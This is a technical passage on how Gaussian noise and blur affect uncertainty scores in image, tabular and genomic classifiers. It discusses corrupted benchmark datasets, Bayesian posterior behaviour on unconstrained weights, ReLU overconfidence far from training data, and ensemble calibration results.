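The table of weights $k$ is the kernel, and the operation is a convolution. (Strictly, a convolution flips the kernel first, which makes no difference when the kernel is symmetric.) A box blur of width $n$ gives each of the $n^2$ pixels in a square the same weight, $1/n^2$. A Gaussian blur gives nearer pixels more weight, in proportion to $\exp(-(a^2 + b^2)/2s^2)$. A larger $s$ spreads the average more widely.

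A single row of pixels can show how noise and blur differ. Suppose the row crosses a bright track, one pixel wide, in dark forest. The table shows the original row after adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ and, separately, after averaging each pixel with its two neighbours. The end pixels have only one neighbour, so their own value counts twice.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
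| Original | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random draw $\varepsilon$ | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Original plus $0.2\varepsilon$ | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Noisy row, after clipping | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Smoothed row | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the noisy row, the track is still the brightest pixel, but it now has false detail around it. The steps between neighbouring pixels add up to 1.2 in the original row, 2.0 in the noisy row and 0.4 in the smoothed row. Smoothing widens the track to three pixels and reduces its contrast with the forest from 0.6 to 0.2. A sharp image of a wider, fainter track would look exactly the same. With Gaussian weights and $s = 1$ over the same three pixels, the track would keep a slight peak, with values of about 0.26, 0.37 and 0.26.

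Noise differs from run to run, while the same blur always gives the same result. Anyone comparing two detectors on noisy images should therefore save the images, or at least the random seed.

### Images with no content

The simplest content-free image is pure noise. In *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested a detector on 10,000 images whose pixels were independent random values between 0 and 1, and on 10,000 images of Gaussian noise. They also used both kinds of noise for electrocardiograms, where each input is a series of 750 values.

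The description of the Gaussian set refers to a "uniform distribution with unit variance", presumably meaning a Gaussian one. A standard deviation of 1 is very large for pixels that range from 0 to 1. If the mean is 0.5, about 62% of the values fall outside that range, and clipping turns them into pure black or pure white. The resulting images look more like extreme impulse noise than the gentle grain a reader might expect from "Gaussian noise".

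Pure noise has none of the brightness levels, colours or shapes of the training images. Shuffling the pixels of a real image keeps its brightness levels and colours but destroys its shapes. A shuffled image of a forest has exactly as many dark green pixels as the original, so a detector can't distinguish the two by their average colour.

Neighbouring pixels are similar in most photographs but unrelated in shuffled images and pure noise, which distinguishes them from photographs. Smoothing the noise removes this difference and leaves soft patches that vary slowly across the image. It also makes the image much greyer by reducing contrast. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, and averaging over 3 × 3 squares divides that by three, to about 0.10. Restoring normal contrast requires stretching the values afterwards.

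*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) puts many such images into one test set. Its main collection is 3.1 million photographs of small objects, mostly food, falling past a camera in a prototype sorting machine. The synthetic part has 500 generated images of each of 25 types, meant to imitate camera failures, damaged data and transmission errors. The types include uniform and Gaussian noise, smooth noise, shuffled pixels with and without smoothing, stripes, blobs, and plain black, white or coloured images.

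Some types are specific to the sorting machine, which photographs everything against a blue background. One is a plain blue image, roughly what the camera would record if nothing fell past it. Another is a randomly coloured shape, such as a triangle or ellipse, on blue. A third swaps the colour channels of a real photograph, for example red with green. This type keeps some of the original content, since an almond in the wrong colours still has the shape and texture of an almond. Krumpl and colleagues found that, in the features of their wheat classifier, these images lay closer to the familiar ones than other synthetic images did. An average over all 25 types therefore combines results for altered photographs and for images made from scratch.

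### The standard collections

Three public collections of corrupted images make results easier to compare, because everyone can download the same files.

| Collection | Original images | Corruption types | Severities | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-C | handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 15 | 1 | 150,000 |
| CIFAR-10-C | small colour pictures, 32 × 32 pixels | 15 | 5 | 750,000 |
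| ImageNet-C | photographs in 1,000 classes | 15 | 5 | 3.75 million |

ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C use the same four groups of corruptions. The noise group has Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The blur group has defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur. The weather group has snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the digital group has contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation within each severity level, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

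Plain Gaussian blur belongs to a set of four extra corruptions, separate from the main 15, for developing and tuning methods. The other three are speckle noise (which is stronger on brighter pixels), splashes on the lens and changes in colour saturation. Not everyone keeps the two sets separate. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types at five severities, which makes 80 combinations instead of 75, and presented some of their results for Gaussian blur. Two averages over "the ImageNet-C corruptions" may therefore cover different corruptions.

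To build *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) started with 31 corruptions and kept 15 that were varied, plausible and harmful to accuracy but left the digits readable when checked by eye. They tuned each corruption to a single strength, so the dataset can't show how a score changes as damage increases. Many of the corruptions have little to do with noise or smoothing, such as shifting, rotating or shearing the digit, drawing a zigzag across it, or keeping only its outlines. The standard 15 include neither plain Gaussian noise nor Gaussian blur.

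### Patient records and genetic sequences

Smoothing averages neighbouring values, so it only makes sense when those values are related, as they are in an electrocardiogram. In a patient record, the column next to age may be blood pressure, and averaging the two would be meaningless. Corruptions of tabular data therefore usually change one column at a time.

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, built corrupted test sets from intensive care records used to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Each record had 588 features, such as the maximum of a measurement over part of the first 48 hours. They multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10 for every patient in the test set, then used AUROC to measure how well several scores, including predictive entropy and mutual information, separated the corrupted records from the originals. They repeated this for 100 features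 and averaged the results, then did the same with factors of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A factor of 10 or 1,000 could imitate a unit or decimal-point error, but the largest factors produce values no patient could have.

Genetic sequences consist of letters, which can't be averaged with their neighbours or made slightly larger. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, worked with networks that predict which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA or RNA. A protein recognises a short pattern of letters called a motif. In one experiment, they generated random 150-letter DNA sequences with no planted motif, similar to pure-noise images. However, they used these sequences for training as well as testing, so the experiment measures the effect of uninformative training data, not how a network trained on sequences with motifs reacts to sequences without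 them.

Saran and colleagues also shuffled real sequences while keeping the counts of each letter and each pair of adjacent letters. For example, ACAGA and AGACA both contain the pairs AC, CA, AG and GA once each, but only the first contains CAG. This resembles shuffling pixels, but it keeps some of the relations between neighbours. They used the shuffled copies to check which letters the network relied on, but the copies could also test an uncertainty score.

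To test on natural unfamiliar inputs, they cut eight coronavirus genomes into pieces as long as the human training sequences. Besides the AUROC, they reported how many viral pieces scored above the 95th percentile of the human test sequences' scores. This threshold is realistic because a user can set it before seeing any virus.

### Running the test

With corrupted copies, the usual test is short enough to write out in full:

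```
train the members on clean training inputs
choose the corruption types and severities

clean_scores = [score(x) for x in clean test inputs]

for each corruption type t:
    for each severity s:
        bad_scores = [score(corrupt(x, t, s)) for x in clean test inputs]
        AUROC[t, s] = share of pairs (clean, bad) in which bad scores higher
```

The score is predictive entropy or mutual information. The clean inputs must come from the test set, because networks tend to be more confident on their training images. Using those as the clean group would make any corruption look easier to detect.

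Each corrupted image is made from a clean one, but the AUROC doesn't use this pairing. It measures how often a randomly chosen corrupted image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two clean images score 0.1 and 0.5, and blur raises both scores by 0.2, to 0.3 and 0.7. The blurred version of the first image still scores lower than the clean version of the second, so the AUROC is only 0.75 even though blur raised both scores. The AUROC is the right measure for a detector in use, which has no clean version to compare against. The average change in score per image is more informative for studying how a network responds to blur.

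Noise can also be used to test how robust a detector is. Krumpl and colleagues added Gaussian noise at five strengths, with $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.1, to find out how well detectors could still tell almonds from other objects in poor images. Their detectors had to work despite the noise, whereas the test above requires a detector to flag it, so a detector that reacts strongly to noise may do well in the test above and badly in this one.

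### Choices that change the result

For most classifiers, software first normalises pixel values from the 0 to 1 range by subtracting the average brightness of the training images and dividing by the standard deviation, which might be 0.25. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ then has a strength of 0.4 at the network's input if it is added before this step, but 0.1 if it is added after. A paper that reports $\sigma$ without the order therefore leaves the noise strength uncertain by a factor of four. Blur is much less sensitive to the order, because its weights add up to one and averaging then normalising gives the same result as normalising then averaging. The results differ at the image border if the software fills in missing neighbours with zeros, because zero means black before normalisation and average grey after it.

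The order of corruption and standardisation matters even more for tabular data. Take a heart rate of 80 in a group with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 15. Multiplied by 10 and then standardised, it becomes about 48. Standardised first, it is −0.33, and multiplying by 10 gives −3.3, which is unusual but not absurd. Ulmer and colleagues standardised their features and filled gaps with the mean, but the main text of *Trust Issues* doesn't specify whether they did this before or after multiplying values to corrupt them. If the multiplication came last, the filled-in values would be exactly 0, and any record whose multiplied value had been filled in would be identical to the original, even with a factor of 10,000.

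Clipping affects dark and bright images most. On a black pixel, it sets every negative draw to 0 and keeps the positive ones, so noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ raises the average brightness of a black area to about 0.08. Handwritten digits on black therefore get a greyer background as well as grain, and a detector may respond to either. Without clipping, the average stays at 0, but the network receives negative values, which could make the corruption detectable even though no image file could contain them.

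A blur's effect depends on its width relative to the image. A kernel five pixels wide covers 16% of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, but only 2% of an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for larger networks. Resizing can also change the strength of noise. The photographs in ICONIC-444 are between 256 and 1,024 pixels wide, and Krumpl and colleagues resized all of them to 256. If someone added noise before resizing, shrinking the largest images by averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels would reduce the noise to a quarter of its strength, while the smallest images would keep all of it.

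Severity numbers do not measure harm on a common scale, so severity 3 fog and severity 3 brightness are not necessarily equally harmful. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog hides the object more often. To compare classifiers, they add up a classifier's errors over the five severities of a corruption and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, on the same images. This keeps hard corruptions from dominating the average, but it makes the result depend on AlexNet's particular weaknesses.

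Automatic measures of image quality do not reliably predict which images a network will find hard, so they are a poor way to put all corruptions on one scale. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network*, tested four such measures on all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in ImageNet-C. Across three networks, the rank correlation between measured quality and accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.43.

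Averaging over severities can also hide how a detector's performance changes with severity. One detector might have AUROCs of 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.95 as blur increases, and another 0.66, 0.68, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.74. Both average 0.70, but the first is no better than chance on the mildest blur and very good on the heaviest, while the second is mediocre throughout. Pooling the blurred images doesn't help, because with equal numbers at each severity the pooled AUROC equals this average. Ovadia and colleagues avoided the problem by plotting each severity separately, with the median, quartiles and extremes over the 16 corruption types.

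A corruption stops being unfamiliar once the network has trained on it. Mu and Gilmer found that a network trained on clean digits averaged 91.2% accuracy on MNIST-C. Further training on the corruption used in the test raised this to over 99%, but training on all 31 corruptions except that one gave only 92.6%. They didn't measure uncertainty, but the same caution applies, because training on blurred digits is likely to make a network less uncertain about them.

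But leaving out the exact corruption may not be enough. In the same experiment, accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56% to 87% without any training on shifts, presumably because some of the other 30 corruptions also move parts of the digit. Accuracy on digits with an inverted stripe, however, fell from 91% to 75%. Ordinary training methods also overlap with test corruptions. For example, many developers crop training images at random, which resembles shifting them. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow random cropping and even training on uniform noise, but they discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it.

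Tuning a detector on the test corruption causes a similar problem, even without retraining. Many detection methods have adjustable settings, and Krumpl and colleagues tried 16 combinations for one method. Choosing the best combination on the test images would have favoured that method over one with no settings to adjust. They instead chose it using photographs from six classes of non-food objects, which they left out of the test.

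PE and MI also depend on settings, because although their formulas have none, the members they are computed from do. With Monte Carlo dropout, the user chooses which layers drop units and how often. Saran and colleagues varied both on the same trained networks, using the spread of the predicted probability as their score, which ranked inputs much as MI did. On clean simulated DNA, the median score ranged from about 0.00002, with a quarter of the units off in the last layer only, to 0.16, with half off in every dropout layer. Accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 94.4%, so checking it would not reveal that the scores had changed by a factor of several thousand.

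## Why should noise or blur make a model uncertain, and when does it not?

Predictive entropy and mutual information depend only on the members' probabilities, so a corruption raises them only if it makes individual members less sure or makes them disagree. Noise can cause disagreement by activating weights that the training data left undetermined. Blur does this much less, so it has to raise uncertainty in another way.

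### Weights that the data leave undetermined

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces one effect of noise to "dead pixels", which never change across the training images. In the handwritten digits of MNIST, many pixels near the border are black in every training image.

In a fully connected network, each unit $j$ of the first layer computes a weighted sum of all the pixels $x_i$, adds a constant $b_j$ and applies a simple function $\phi$:

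$$z_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

If pixel $i$ is 0 in every training image, the product $x_i w_{ij}$ is 0 for any value of the weight $w_{ij}$, so the training data don't constrain that weight.

Bayesian training starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights before any data arrive, which is usually a Gaussian centred on 0. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, the probability that the network gives to the training labels. Izmailov and colleagues prove a lemma about dead pixels. If the prior treats $w_{ij}$ as independent of all the other weights, then

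$$p(W \mid D) = p(W_{\text{rest}} \mid D)\; p(w_{ij})$$

where $W$ is the full set of weights, $W_{\text{rest}}$ is all of them except $w_{ij}$, and $D$ is the training data. The proof is short. The likelihood doesn't contain $w_{ij}$, so the prior for that weight passes through the multiplication unchanged. After 60,000 digits, the distribution of this weight is exactly what it was before the first one, and every sample from the posterior has its own random value there.

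This does no harm on clean digits, but Gaussian noise gives the dead pixels nonzero values, which each posterior sample multiplies by different random weights. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 for MNIST, and noise with a standard deviation of 3. If 100 pixels are dead, their contributions to one unit sum to a random number with a standard deviation of about 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3. For comparison, a whole clean digit of 784 pixels, normalised to a variance of 1, would give a standard deviation of about 2.8 with random weights of the same size.

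Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights instead of sampling many. It usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that plays the role of the Gaussian prior. The data have no influence on a dead pixel's weight, so the penalty pulls it towards 0. The single optimised network then ignores any noise in that pixel.

### Any fixed relation between pixels has the same effect

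One could crop dead pixels away, but the problem is more general. It arises whenever some weighted sum of the pixels has the same value in every training image, which is called a linear dependency. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equally bright. Their joint contribution to a unit can be written as

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = \frac{(w_1 + w_2)(x_1 + x_2)}{2} + \frac{(w_1 - w_2)(x_1 - x_2)}{2}$$

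The second term is always 0 in training, so the data constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Noise makes the pixels unequal, so the random difference between the weights starts to affect the output. Izmailov and colleagues prove the same for any linear dependency among the pixels, given independent Gaussian priors of equal variance on the first layer's weights and biases. The posterior equals the prior along the direction that the training data don't constrain, while the optimised network has a value of 0 there. Their result also covers dead pixels after normalisation, which changes the value of black from 0 to a fixed negative number.

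The researchers checked the result on MNIST with principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Along the directions in which digits hardly vary, the posterior samples' weights were spread almost exactly as widely as under the prior, and the optimised network's weights were close to 0. They then added noise along only the 50 least variable directions. The optimised network was very robust to this noise, but the average over posterior samples was not. With noise along the 50 most variable directions, the two were about equally robust.

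Convolutional networks apply the same small filter everywhere in the image, so no weight belongs to a single corner pixel. The argument applies instead to the patches the filter covers, such as squares of 5 × 5 pixels. Shifting a digit sideways barely changes its patches, whereas Gaussian noise adds variation to them in every direction, which suggests that noise should do more damage. Convolutional networks sampled from the posterior did perform well under shifts and badly under noise.

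### Lost accuracy is not the same as detection

Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most faithful of the common methods. In the paper's best-known result, a 20-layer convolutional network sampled this way was over five percentage points more accurate than the optimised version on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. But on the most strongly pixelated pictures, it classified only 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the optimised network.

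Pixelation isn't noise, though. It redraws the picture in coarse squares, which removes detail inside each square and adds sharp edges between them, so these figures don't isolate the effect of random weights. The results for a fully connected network on MNIST come closer:

| Accuracy | Clean digits | Gaussian noise | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimised network | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% |
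| Variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% |

Faithful sampling lowered performance by 27 points under noise but by fewer than 5 under motion blur. Variational inference did better under noise, apparently because it is a cruder approximation. It treats the weights as independent, so the difference between two weights can't vary freely while their sum stays fixed.

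If posterior samples react differently to noise, their predictions should diverge and MI should rise. This is an inference, because Izmailov and colleagues did not measure MI, but one of their propositions makes it plausible. If a dead pixel becomes bright enough, each sample's predicted class depends only on that sample's weights, not on the digit, provided that the other weights are bounded and one class is clearly ahead. Samples with different random weights can then predict different classes, although the proposition doesn't establish that they will.

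The averaged prediction could lose accuracy because the members scatter over many digits, which gives a high MI, or because they agree on the wrong one, which gives a low MI. The paper's closest measure for distinguishing these cases is calibration error, the gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the posterior average had a larger calibration error than the optimised network under the strongest impulse noise and pixelation.

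Suppose the training inputs for a linear regression all lie in a flat subspace, and a new input is displaced from it at right angles by a vector $v$. If each weight has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$, the displacement changes the members' predictions by random amounts with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha \lVert v \rVert$. The members disagree more the further the input moves, but their average prediction does not change. In a neural network, the random contributions pass through non-linear functions and no longer cancel, so the displacement also reduces accuracy.

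Izmailov and colleagues also tried to restore the accuracy by replacing the usual prior with one that allows little variation along directions in which the training images barely vary. For a convolutional network on MNIST, this raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. The new prior makes the samples react less to the noise, which presumably also makes them disagree less. A prior that helps the network classify noisy digits may therefore make MI worse at flagging them.

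### Ensembles and dropout mostly lack this mechanism

Most detection experiments use deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, which largely avoid this problem. Each member of an ensemble is an optimised network whose unused weights are near 0, so the same noise has almost no effect on it. Dropout starts from one optimised network, and switching off some of its units doesn't give the dead pixels any more influence.

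Weight decay is only part of the reason. Without it, the unused weights would keep their random starting values, which are usually small. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks without weight decay from several starting ranges, the narrowest between −0.001 and 0.001 and the widest between −1 and 1. Smaller starting weights gave better accuracy on most corruptions. So it seems that an ensemble with large starting weights and no weight decay would keep some of the posterior's random reactions to noise, and perhaps have a higher MI on noisy images.

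Ensembles still respond to corruption. In the satellite study by Anumasa and colleagues, average MI rose more than tenfold under medium blur. The rise more likely came from blur weakening features the networks use than from random weights on unused directions. Networks with different random starts may rely on edges, textures and colours to different degrees, so losing fine detail would affect their predictions differently. It would also leave each network with less evidence for any class, which would raise expected entropy. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

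### Why blur differs from noise

Noise enlarges the differences between neighbouring pixels, while blur shrinks them. In the two-pixel formula above, averaging the pixels brings $x_1 - x_2$ closer to 0, so a random difference between the weights has less effect. Blur also has little effect on the dead pixels in the corners, which stay black because a narrow blur spreads the strokes of a digit by only a pixel or two.

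Unused directions can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. Among the corruptions of CIFAR-10, the 20-layer network sampled from the posterior was most vulnerable to noise and blur. Unused directions explain the noise result well, but blur must also do harm in another way, most obviously by removing detail that the network needs.

Density models show the contrast more starkly. Such a model doesn't classify images. It learns how probable each image would be under the training distribution, and a detector flags images with a low likelihood. A normalising flow does this by turning images into plain Gaussian noise through a series of reversible steps, which allow an exact calculation of the likelihood. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, built a flow that splits each image into a smoothed copy and the remaining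 fine detail, then learns how probable the detail is given the copy. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested it on corrupted ones:

| AUROC of the likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 42.1% | 16.4% | 10.5% | 7.4% | 4.4% |

The average for blur is about 16%, far below chance. The model scored blurred pictures as better examples of CIFAR-10 than the real ones, and more so as the blur increased.

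In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) found the same with a newer type of flow, whose likelihood had an AUROC of 100% for Gaussian noise and 20% for Gaussian blur. Even among clean pictures, the flow gave the highest likelihoods to simple ones with plain backgrounds.

To see how this happens, suppose a toy model describes only the difference $d$ between two neighbouring pixels, as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of one difference is $-d^2/0.02$, which averages −0.5 on clean images. Adding independent noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to both pixels triples the variance of the difference and lowers the average to −1.5. Smoothing that shrinks every difference to a third of its size raises the average from −0.5 to −0.06. Over 3,000 independent differences, roughly the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, noise lowers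 the total log-likelihood by 3,000 and smoothing raises it by about 1,300.

A corruption's name doesn't reliably predict its effect. Viviers and colleagues' flow detected frosted-glass blur with an average AUROC of 92%, probably because this blur scatters nearby pixels and so creates new fine detail. Its AUROC for lowered contrast was only 10%, since lowering the contrast shrinks the differences between pixels, as ordinary blur does.

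A score with an AUROC near 0 still separates the two groups, but in the wrong direction. Reversing it would catch heavy blur but miss all the noise. Viviers and colleagues instead measured how far the likelihood and the size of its gradient with respect to the image were from their usual values, in either direction. With this two-sided score, the AUROC for noise stayed above 99%, while for blur it ranged from 50%, which is no better than chance, at the lowest severity to 89% at the highest.

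PE and MI could fail on smooth images in a similar way to likelihoods, although they don't necessarily decrease as an image becomes smoother. A heavily blurred forest might look like open water, and if every ensemble member confidently classified it as water, both scores would be low. A detector that responds strongly to noise may therefore still miss blur.

### Why uncertainty need not grow with distance

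In the linear regression example, disagreement grew without limit as the input moved away from the training data. Disagreement between classifiers can't do this, because their probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1. Many classifiers become more confident far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this almost always happens in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output 0 for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged.

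The argument starts from the fact that each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the whole network is one linear formula, with logits

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

where $V$ is a table of slopes, with one row for each class and one column for each feature, and $a$ is a list of constants. A network has a finite number of on–off patterns, and each pattern applies in one region of the input space. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't enter it again. An input that moves outwards along a straight line must therefore end up in a single region and stay there. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, and softmax gives almost all the probability to the class whose logit grows fastest.

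Suppose that, in this last region, multiplying one feature by $\alpha$ gives a logit of $4 - \alpha$ for forest and $\alpha$ for pasture:

| Factor $\alpha$ | Forest | Pasture | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The entropy rises as the input approaches the boundary between the two classes, then falls almost to 0 as the input moves further into the other side. So an uncertainty score can detect a moderate change but miss a larger one of the same kind.

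In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extend the analysis to several members and to the scores computed from them. They multiply one feature by an ever larger factor and hold the others fixed. Their theorem assumes that every member is a ReLU network and that $V$ contains no zeros in the last region each member reaches, so every logit responds to every feature. The largest softmax probability, the variance of the members' probabilities, PE and MI then all approach fixed values, so moving an already distant input further away barely changes them.

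The theorem doesn't determine whether the fixed values are high or low. One further assumption makes them easy to work out. If no two classes in a member have the same slope for the growing feature, that member ends up giving a probability of 1 to a single class. Its own entropy is then 0. Expected entropy is 0 as well, PE and MI are equal, and only the members' votes matter. With five members the possible results include these:

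| Votes of five saturated members | Averaged probabilities | PE | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3–2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.2 each | 1.609 | 1.609 |

A 5–0 vote gives the lowest possible scores, even if the input is absurd. A 3–2 vote gives scores that would probably be noticeably higher than those for clean images, but they would be the same whether a feature was 100 or 10,000 times too large.

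The vote depends on how each member extrapolates. If higher values of a feature consistently meant "forest" in the training data, all five members have probably learned that trend and will vote the same way. If the feature never varied in training, posterior samples have random slopes for it, and their votes may well split. This is the limiting case of the dead-pixel mechanism. Members of an ordinary ensemble have slopes close to 0 for such a feature. If the slopes are exactly 0, the theorem's assumption fails and the feature has no effect.

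Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theorem on artificial data with two features and two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. For a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble, they found large open-ended areas in which the uncertainty hardly changed. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. The exceptions lay along the class boundaries. If a boundary runs parallel to a feature's axis, changing that feature doesn't bring the input closer to either class, and $V$ contains zeros. In one example, $V$ had at least one zero at about 6.3% of the plotted points.

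Images can't move arbitrarily far from the training data, because every pixel stays between black and white. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence, though confidence can still be high. Blur fits the theorem even less well, because it averages pixels, and an average never lies outside the range of the values it combines. Stronger blur therefore moves an image towards a uniform colour rather than towards extreme values. The theorem fits tabular data better, such as the intensive care records in which Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà multiplied one feature by up to 10,000. It doesn't cover categorical features, and Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether it holds for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many language models use.

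Hein and colleagues proposed training an image network on both the usual images and inputs from outside the training distribution, teaching the network to give the outside inputs low confidence. For each outside input, the method searches nearby for the point where the network is most confident, then lowers the confidence there. The researchers report much lower confidence far from the training data, with about the same test error as before.

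## What have experiments on corrupted inputs found?

Most experiments find that a classifier's average uncertainty rises as its inputs become noisier or blurrier. Fewer measure whether the rise is large enough to tell a single corrupted input from a clean one. The experiments that measure this report weaker results, especially for mild corruption.

### Calibration under 80 distortions

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks on ImageNet, then tested them on 80 distorted versions of each test set. They compared eight methods. The simplest used the softmax probabilities of one network. Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by one number, chosen on clean images so that confidence matches accuracy. The other six were deep ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, and three methods that model uncertainty only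 in the last layer, using dropout, variational inference or a Gaussian process.

Their main question was whether the networks stayed calibrated. A calibrated network that gives 1,000 predictions a probability of 0.9 should get about 900 of them right. If it gets only 700 right, the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins $B_s$ by confidence and averages these gaps over all $N$ images:

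$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_s) - \text{confidence}(B_s)\big|$$

The table shows the median and upper quartile of the error over the corrupted test sets. Variational inference for the whole network was too hard to train on ImageNet. The last-layer Gaussian process did no better than the other last-layer methods, and its results appear only in an appendix.

| Calibration error | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
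|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

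Calibration worsened for every method as the corruption became more severe. Ensembles performed best, although on CIFAR-10 they beat dropout only in the harder cases. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly corrupted images but much less well on badly corrupted ones, so good calibration on clean data does not reliably predict good calibration after a shift.

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as a single network, which might have explained its better performance. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in single networks and in dropout networks. The wider networks did no better under medium or strong corruption. Ensembles of up to 50 networks improved somewhat further, but most of the gain came from the first five networks.

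The methods ranked similarly on most of the other data. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, however, variational inference did best, even though it was the least accurate method on clean digits. Dropout also overtook ensembles on one measure of prediction quality for online advertising records, once more than 60% of the entries were replaced with random categories.

Good calibration does not guarantee good detection. Calibration measures how closely confidence matches accuracy across a group of images, not whether a blurred image scores differently from a clean one. A calibrated network that still recognises almost all slightly brightened images should remain confident about them, so its confidence would be of little use for detecting the brightening.

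### Later tests of ensembles

Later work on CIFAR-10-C confirms that ensembles are more accurate than single networks at every severity, but the advantage is small. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) reports these accuracies:

| Severity | 0 (clean) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.7% | 81.4% | 75.5% | 70.1% | 63.8% | 53.5% |
| Standard ensemble | 91.6% | 84.1% | 78.5% | 73.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |

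A single model and an ensemble both lose about 36 percentage points of accuracy between clean images and the highest corruption severity. Ensembling therefore does little to prevent the loss, and it helps more by making confidence fall along with accuracy.

The genomics study by Saran and colleagues supports using five networks in an ensemble. They ranked RNA sequences by how much the predictions of ten networks differed, then repeated this with smaller groups from the same ten. The ranking from five networks had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from all ten, compared with 0.77 for two. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the five networks are half of the ten.

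The same study shows that ensembles are not always the best calibrated. In a task that identified cell types from gene activity, the ensemble was right about 99% of the time with an average confidence of only 75%, because its members' predictions differed even on cells that they all classified correctly. Its calibration error was 0.24, against 0.09 for dropout and 0.004 for variational inference. These cells were uncorrupted, so the result does not contradict the findings on blurred photographs, but it suggests that ensembles may not do best on every kind of data.

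### Average uncertainty on satellite and leaf images

Anumasa and colleagues measured PE and MI on corrupted satellite images. They used five spiking networks, whose units send each other only zeros and ones over a series of time steps. The networks had learned to sort EuroSAT images, resized to 64 × 64 pixels, into ten land-cover classes. The table lists the average scores with their standard deviations (SD) across images, ordered from the weakest response to the strongest.

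| Change to the image | PE, mean | PE, SD | MI, mean | MI, SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 0.183 | 0.023 | 0.074 |
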